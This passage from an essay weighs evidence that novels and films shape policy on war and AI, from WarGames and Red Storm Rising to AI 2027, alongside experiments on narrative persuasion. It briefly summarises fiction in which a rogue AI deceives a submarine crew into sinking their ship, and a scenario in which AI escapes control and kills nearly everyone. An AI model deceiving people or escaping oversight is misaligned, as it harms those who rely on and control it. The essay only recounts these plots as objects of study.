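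The case supports Stavridis and Ackerman fairly well. The knowledge existed, but the people at the top lacked it until a film brought it to them. The government's response was less encouraging. NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing the country's computers, but Congress, worried about civil liberties, took that power away. Kaplan says the issue then vanished from high-level politics for about a dozen years, until real intrusions shocked a new set of officials who had forgotten the directive or never heard of it.

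The film also played a part in Congress, where committees watched clips from it while they considered the first federal laws against hacking. Real break-ins contributed too. In the summer of 1983, investigators traced intrusions at the Los Alamos laboratory and a New York cancer hospital to a group of young hackers from Milwaukee, one of whom testified that September. Legislators might well have acted without the film, though their work would perhaps have drawn less attention.

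Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the Camp David screening, told MEL Magazine that films did not shape Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, because his opinions were settled long before he saw them. Weinberg accepted, however, that *WarGames* stayed on the president's mind. Both statements can be true, because a president with firm views about the Soviet Union may have had none about computer security, where a film could more easily influence him.

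### Reagan, Tom Clancy and Reykjavik

Stavridis told the Carnegie Council that *2034* was not "a Tom Clancy techno thriller", but the best-documented case of a president taking a war novel seriously involves Ronald Reagan and Clancy's *Red Storm Rising*. In that novel, published in August 1986, the Soviet Union attacks Western Europe and NATO wins without nuclear weapons. On 11 and 12 October, Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik and, by the British account, offered to abolish all American and Soviet nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed over limits on Reagan's missile-defence programme.

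Margaret Thatcher telephoned Reagan on 13 October, appalled. Her private secretary, Charles Powell, made a note of the call, which is now public. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88*, Powell recorded that she repeatedly raised the Soviet advantage in conventional forces and that Reagan's answers were vague: "I think we could have a strategy to meet that." Reagan then recommended *Red Storm Rising* to her as an excellent picture of Soviet intentions and strategy.

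In an article quoted at length in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave use Clancy to explain how fiction might affect policy. They argue that a story gives readers a "synthetic experience", a mental picture that works much like a memory or something learned from a textbook and can even displace accurate information. Readers, in their view, don't simply keep the facts and discard the fiction. Daniel and Musgrave report that Reagan read *Red Storm Rising* to prepare for Reykjavik and that it helped persuade him that American conventional superiority made nuclear weapons unnecessary and dangerous. In Congress, Senator Dan Quayle quoted the novel in support of anti-satellite weapons, and another member said that its case for a strong merchant fleet probably had more impact than "all the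 charts and graphs we could pull together".

If Stavridis and Ackerman are right about Reagan, his example is awkward support for the idea that fiction keeps the peace. The conventional balance in Europe favoured the Soviet side, as Thatcher kept telling him, so Clancy's novel would have misled him on the most important point. The plot is also hard to reconcile with what he did. Clancy's Soviet leader seems to be a reformer and makes generous peace proposals, but they are a trick to divide the West before the attack. As the Margaret Thatcher Foundation points out, a reader who took the book as a guide to Soviet intentions would have trusted Gorbachev less.

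The plan to abolish nuclear weapons did not come from Clancy either. Some of the ideas discussed at Reykjavik had appeared in a letter that Gorbachev published in January 1986, seven months before the novel. At most, the book could have made Reagan more confident that Europe would be safe without the weapons. Benjamin Griffin, a US Army historian, defends a version of this claim in *Reagan's War Stories* (War on the Rocks). He says that Reagan treated the novel as a credible war game and that it influenced his negotiations with Gorbachev. However, Griffin's work is not quite independent of the work of the political scientists Daniel and Musgrave. They cite him for the novel's effect at Reykjavik, and the abstract of his *The Good Guys Win* (2018) uses their term "synthetic experiences".

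Powell's note proves only that Reagan admired the book the day after the summit. When the British government released the note, Smith (2015) reported for NPR, in *Britain's National Archives Releases Thatcher's Secret Cabinet Papers*, that the two leaders had spoken before the summit. This small error makes Reagan's recommendation look like part of his preparation for the summit, and so makes the book's influence seem clearer than it was. The offer was also short-lived, because by the end of October Reagan's officials had moved American policy back to a more conventional view of deterrence.

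### Biden, Vance and AI

The closest equivalent for AI came in 2023, when Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. On 30 October that year, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety-test results. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who had watched the film with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

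Reed's "if" matters because Biden was already worried. His administration had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in 2022 and called in the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July, nine days after the film opened, the White House announced safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order. Reed also described Biden's reaction to fake images of himself and to software that can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. These were demonstrations of real technology, and the order deals with the labelling of AI-generated content at some length. The film may have added urgency to work that was well under way, but no public evidence suggests it did more. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

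Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which is closer to useful fiction. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published this month-by-month scenario, with extensive research notes, in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own AI research and China steals one of its models. The story then has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which the Americans slow down enough to keep control. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He also thought the Catholic Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI.

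No one has traced a change of policy to *AI 2027*. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, before the scenario came out, Vance had argued against heavy regulation and for American leadership in AI. The administration's July 2025 action plan was titled *Winning the Race*. In his answer to Douthat, Vance reasoned that a country cannot stop because its rival will not, which is the same reasoning that leads the characters in the scenario to disaster. Either the warning failed to persuade him or, like Reagan with *The Day After*, he found support in it for what he already thought.

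No public document or official's account ties a government decision to *2034* or *2054*. Penguin Random House's *“2034” Novel by Ackerman and Stavridis Launched with WIRED Magazine Takeover* quotes praise from two former defence secretaries, Jim Mattis and Robert Gates, but both had left office and were recommending a book to the public. Gallagher's reading list for the Air Force Academy's institute comes closer to official use, but a place on it does not show that a novel influenced a decision.

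### *The Invasion of 1910*

Stories can also alert a government to an imaginary danger, and Britain before the First World War is the standard example. In March 1906 the Daily Mail began to serialise *The Invasion of 1910* by William Le Queux, a popular thriller writer, in which a German army lands on the east coast and fights its way to London. Field Marshal Lord Roberts, who was campaigning for compulsory military training, helped plan the fictional invasion and endorsed the book. The paper's owner, Lord Northcliffe, had the invaders' route changed to pass through towns where he hoped to sell more copies, and men in Prussian uniforms advertised the serial in London's streets. The book sold about a million copies.

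The prime minister, Henry Campbell-Bannerman, told Parliament that such a story would inflame opinion abroad and alarm the more ignorant public at home. It had its influence through its readers instead. Le Queux later wrote *Spies of the Kaiser* (1909), which he presented as fact in the form of fiction and in which he claimed that Britain had over 5,000 German agents. People wrote to him and to newspapers about suspicious foreigners, and he passed letters on to a friend, Lieutenant Colonel James Edmonds, who ran the War Office's small counter-espionage section. Edmonds counted five reported spy cases in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909.

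In March 1909 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, set up a committee on foreign espionage under Richard Haldane, the war secretary. Edmonds was its chief witness. Much of his evidence came from members of the public, who had learned what to look for from the country's most widely read stories. Lord Esher, a member of the committee, thought Edmonds ridiculous. Haldane was sceptical at first, but his committee reported that an extensive system of German espionage undoubtedly existed. The Secret Service Bureau, from which MI5 and MI6 descend, began work that October.

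Germany's navy ran a small number of agents in Britain, mainly to gather information about the Royal Navy, but Le Queux's secret network of waiters and barbers did not exist. This is a very clear case of threat inflation, because the fiction prompted the reports, which officials then took as independent confirmation of it.

The bureau may have had other causes. In the month that Asquith appointed the committee, Britain was in a panic over how fast Germany was building battleships, and Germany really was building them. The War Office and the Admiralty also wanted better intelligence from inside Germany, and gathering it became half of the bureau's job. Britain would probably have founded something like the bureau before long, and it proved useful once the war came. But the spy scare made ordinary German residents into suspects, and when war broke out the public was ready to believe almost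 anything about them. Le Queux's novel seems to have had considerable influence, though little of it was the kind its backers intended. Roberts wanted it to bring about compulsory military service, which did not arrive until 1916, when the army was running out of men.

Stavridis and Ackerman are far more careful writers than Le Queux, and they want to prevent a war with China, whereas he wanted Britain to arm for one with Germany. But they too describe a foreign power preparing a surprise attack, and readers may remember the attack better than the American mistakes that led to it.

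### Why certain cases become famous

Anecdotes of this kind become more impressive as people repeat them. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* says that Erskine Childers's spy novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) apparently helped to convince Winston Churchill, as head of the Admiralty, to move the navy to northern bases. But Churchill took that job in 1911, and Childers wrote in his postscript that the government had already selected a site on the Forth for a North Sea base while the book was in press. The story survives because the novel fits the decision so well, but a novelist who reads the same newspapers as the government will often reach similar conclusions.

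A leader's fondness for a book may not show that it changed the leader's mind. In *Popular Culture Matters* (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues, 2019), a symposium on Daniel and Musgrave's article, David Sylvan objects that officials who quoted Clancy may have picked up his novels because they already agreed with him. Quayle, for instance, would probably have liked anti-satellite weapons without reading a thriller. Valerie Hudson doubts in the same symposium that public admissions of influence are enough evidence, because any one person carries around so many contradictory stories. Reagan, for example, saw hundreds of films as president, including Errol Flynn's *Robin Hood* on the afternoon before ABC broadcast *The Day After*.

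Daniel and Musgrave reply that the bias can also run the other way. They compare popular culture to dark matter, which physicists cannot see directly but need in order to explain how galaxies hold together. Officials readily credit a briefing or a serious book but may be embarrassed to credit a thriller, so the record could well omit some cases while exaggerating others. This is plausible, and it means that collecting more anecdotes cannot settle the size of the effect. They propose other methods, including experiments in which the researcher, rather than the reader, decides who gets the story.

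## Experiments on whether stories change minds about war and AI

Since the 1990s, psychologists and political scientists have run the kind of experiments that Daniel and Musgrave proposed. Most participants were students or online volunteers, and few of the stories were about war. Much of this research starts from the idea, which Ackerman shares, that a story affects people differently from an editorial.

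### Absorption in a story

Psychologists call the proposed process narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) described it as a blend of attention, imagery and feeling in which readers lose touch with some facts about the real world. People lost in a story raise fewer objections because, unlike people weighing an argument, they mostly don't compare it with what they already know. Green and Brock thought a story might also persuade because it resembles real experience and because readers come to care about the characters.

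They measured absorption by asking readers to rate 15 statements from one to seven, for a total between 15 and 105. One statement was that readers could picture themselves in the scene, and another was that their minds had wandered. In the first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Afterwards the more absorbed readers rated such violence as slightly more common than the less absorbed did, scoring 11.35 against 10.26 on an index made from two eight-point questions. In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the text and circled "false notes", places where it contradicted a fact or made no sense. The more absorbed readers circled about four on average, and the others between ten and eleven.

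The result on false notes is more welcome for novelists than for defence planners, because a reader caught up in the plot may not notice when a detail is implausible. Jacobsen, for example, complains that the hacking in *2034* is "cyber magic" and rings false.

The students in these experiments were not assigned a level of absorption, so something else about the absorbed readers might explain their beliefs. Green and Brock dealt with this in a fourth experiment on 258 students, using a gentler story about a starving boy and his dog on an ice floe. They told some readers to look for words too difficult for a child of about ten. This lowered absorption by about five points, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied about loyalty and friendship. Absorption therefore seems to cause some of the change in belief. In a review, Green and Appel (2024) say only that stories change people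 "at least temporarily", which leaves open how long the change lasts.

### How large the effect is

Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled 77 experimental comparisons of films, television and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story moved people in its intended direction by an average of 0.236 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who had seen or heard the story would rank above about 59% of those who had not, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. The average was 0.322 in laboratory experiments and 0.112 in field experiments, where conditions were closer to ordinary life. The field estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

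These are respectable effects for a single film or series, but the analysis gives less support to Stavridis and Ackerman's specific claims. Only 14 comparisons set a story against a non-narrative message with the same content. The stories did better by 0.231 standard deviations on average, with a margin of error from −0.133 to 0.595, so it is not yet clear that a story works better than an equally informative editorial. Only four studies measured whether a story made people give an issue higher priority, and their combined result was also inconclusive. This gap is a problem for their case, because fiction that corrects failures of imagination would have to make people give neglected dangers higher priority.

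Stories made to educate had almost the same effect (0.233) as stories made to entertain (0.241). This gives no reason to expect Singer and Cole's commissioned stories to persuade better or worse than a novel written for the general public, although the two groups of studies covered different subjects. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the real advantage of stories may be that more people choose to watch or listen to them. Stavridis makes the same argument for his novels, but none of the experiments tested it by letting people choose between a story and a plainer version. The analysis also left out novels, and most of its studies dealt with health or prejudice.

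### Nuclear war, killer robots and rebellion

*The Day After* depressed Reagan but didn't change his stated policy. It also gave researchers a rare chance to study a war story with a huge audience. At least three teams, including the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, surveyed Americans before and after it. For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of people across the country before and after the film on the evening it aired. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and surveyed the same households again afterwards.

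*Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that the film had little impact on public opinion about a nuclear freeze, though it drew many Americans into the debate. Both supporters and opponents of a freeze had expected viewers to absorb the images and act on them. Some viewers did become more active, but others were only worried, and some were stubborn or apathetic. Opinion may have shifted little partly because polls in 1982 had already found as many as eight in ten people in favour of a freeze, which left few to convert. Schofield and Pavelchak asked instead how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether they thought their own political action could help to prevent it, among other questions. They concluded that press reports of the opinion polls had given the wrong impression of the film's impact.

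None of these surveys could cleanly isolate the film's effect, because viewers had chosen to watch it and weeks of publicity had reached many people who did not. If the film mainly got people talking, that would still matter to Stavridis, who wants readers to think about a war before it comes, but it would not mean the film had changed people's views of what the government should do.

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published a more controlled test, on military AI. Opponents of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots", and supporters accuse them of drawing on fears from films. Young and Carpenter explain in Good Authority that they surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Before asking about the weapons, they also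 asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen. Neither the phrase nor the reminder of science fiction had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. The link with viewing habits proves little, since people who distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous ones. The order of the questions is better evidence, because the researchers controlled it. It suggests that fiction can leave ideas in fans' minds that a later reminder brings out, but the effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers. Young and Carpenter think most Americans oppose such weapons for reasons of their own. Many respondents gave ethical or tactical objections, and few mentioned science fiction.

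Fiction had a clearer effect in three experiments by Calvert Jones and Celia Paris on 272 adults and more than 700 college-age people. In the first, some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, novels about young people rebelling against an unjust regime, and then watched scenes from the film. Compared with people given nothing, they were about eight percentage points more likely to say that violence could be justified against injustice. Jones and Paris report in Good Authority that violent clips from the *Fast and Furious* films had no such effect, so violence on screen was not the cause. In the third experiment, news reports and footage of the Thai government's clashes with protesters in 2013 and 2014 also had little effect, while the fictional rebellion again raised support for that view by seven or eight points.

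This is the best evidence here for Ackerman's belief that a story can do what journalism cannot. It is also a warning to him, because the participants became readier to excuse political violence, an effect few governments would want from a story they commissioned. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found no evidence for the common fear that dark fiction reduces people's trust in politics or their sense that they can influence it. *2034* might make readers dread war, as Stavridis and Ackerman hope, or make them more suspicious of China. An experiment could test this by giving the novel to one group and a factual account of the same dangers to another.

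### Stories and arguments about AI

Recent experiments on public views of AI risk have mostly used arguments or news instead of fiction. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines rather than stories, and some of the headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe. These warnings did not reduce concern about present harms. This is some evidence against the criticism, often made of novels about the singularity, that such stories distract people from existing problems.

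Advocates disagree about whether catastrophe is the right subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and argue that job losses, damaged relationships and mental health engage the public more than extinction does. Several of them work for campaigning or communications organisations, so they have a practical interest in the answer. They would probably find more to use in the disputed death and loss of shared truth in *2054* than in its race to the singularity.

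*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger shift among 89 people surveyed at a talk and discussion at Harvard in March 2026. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a nonfiction book about AI. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This evidence is weaker, because the audience had chosen to come and there was no comparison group. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

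Fiction about AI can also reassure. In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors, people who watched a film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer understanding of such robots afterwards than people who watched another film. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that would otherwise be unsettling. A literature review by Pintér (2026) finds that science fiction's effect on public views of AI depends strongly on context, which fits these mixed results.

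The closest recent test of a defence scenario is in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives under some future event. In one of the paper's two experiments, with 894 adults, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day, some read a scenario about such an attack from a NATO workshop, and the rest used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The personal story raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than the NATO scenario did, and by 0.67 more than the unrelated writing.

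Subtracting one figure from the other suggests that the NATO scenario itself raised support by only about 0.13. The same subtraction for how close the danger felt gives about 0.5. The calculation is rough, since one group read while the other wrote, but it is discouraging for useful fiction because a scenario written by experts made the attack feel a good deal closer and barely changed what people wanted done about it. The system's own stories were less reliable in the other experiment, on cuts to science funding. They again made the problem feel closer but did not significantly raise support for funding compared with unrelated writing.

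Ashkinaze and colleagues also found that absorption mattered less than whether the danger seemed relevant to the reader's own life. A thriller about admirals and presidents may therefore work better on admirals than on the public. Emotion alone doesn't seem to be enough to change minds. In an experiment reported in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read AI-written letters about climate change from an imagined future person. The letters increased empathic concern but did not make climate change seem more certain or more personally connected to them. A letter from the reader's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger. The researchers also suspect that showing several contrasting futures in one message may make the good ones seem less achievable, which could be a problem for a scenario with two endings, such as *AI 2027*.

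### Trials on policymakers

Hardly any of these participants made policy, and officials may respond differently. In 2011, Ross Brownson and colleagues published one of the few trials on policymakers, though it concerned breast cancer screening. Nearly 300 legislators, legislative staff and administrators in six US states received a policy brief that led with either a story or data. Staff found the story-led brief with statewide figures most useful, while legislators preferred the data-led brief with statewide figures.

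The difference is interesting because staff often decide what a legislator reads. It also fits the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's story about a congressional staffer. But Brownson's team asked how useful people found a brief and how likely they were to use it, and did not track whether the briefs affected votes or budgets.

The findings on familiarity may be a better guide to what fiction can do in government. At Harvard the newcomers changed their views most, and in the experiment on science funding the personalised story had almost no effect on the policy views of people who already knew the subject. A novel about naval cyber defence is therefore less likely to sway an admiral who has spent years working on it than a president or a budget official who has never thought about it. Reagan was in the latter position when he watched *WarGames*.

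### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

A story persuades partly through detail, and detail can mislead people about probability. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul about the following year, and they published the results in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

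Those estimates cannot both be right. An invasion and a break can never be more probable than a break alone, because every future that contains both contains the break. The invasion made the break easier to believe because it supplied a reason. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, and the people who made it were professional forecasters.

A novel has many more steps than two. Suppose that a war requires five events, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

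0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17%. Every step looks more likely than not, and a reader who nods at each chapter may finish the book thinking that the war is likely too. A sixth step of the same kind would bring the figure down to about 12%. For most of the events in *2034*, 70% would be a generous estimate.

However, the calculation gives the probability of one plot, not of war. The United States and China could go to war in many other ways, so a reader who dismisses *2034* as far-fetched has learned little about the danger. The Istanbul result also gives Ackerman some support. The forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may have given it a low probability because they didn't think of Poland, although the suppression of the Solidarity movement there had been in the news for months. If so, their imagination failed them slightly, and a story would have helped. After reading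 it, they should have raised their estimate of a break from any cause, while keeping their estimate of a break over Poland below that.

### Caution and prediction in the reader's mind

Stavridis and Ackerman would answer that this misses the point, because they write to caution, not to predict. A warning can be worth heeding if the disaster has a 17% chance of happening, or a 2% chance if it is a nuclear war. But this answer works only if readers also distinguish warnings from predictions, and the evidence that they do is not encouraging.

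Green and Brock told some students that "Murder at the Mall" was a newspaper report and others that it was a short story. In a third experiment, on 274 students, they told another group that it was a doctor's dream. The label did not affect how absorbed the students were, and it mostly did not affect their beliefs. About a third of the students in that experiment could not say correctly afterwards whether the events had happened, even though the label appeared on every page. Merely imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to picture either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then rated the victory they had pictured as more probable.

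Calling a novel a caution might work better than calling it fiction, because the word tells readers how to use the book. But the senior officers who told Stavridis that 2034 was too late a date were already treating it as an estimate. Stavridis and Ackerman could make the difference between a caution and an estimate clearer by printing their own odds in an afterword, both for a war of any kind and for the one in the book. Endnotes like those in *Ghost Fleet* would not do this. They can show readers that a weapon or a weakness is real, but readers may then also trust the plot, which has no source to cite.
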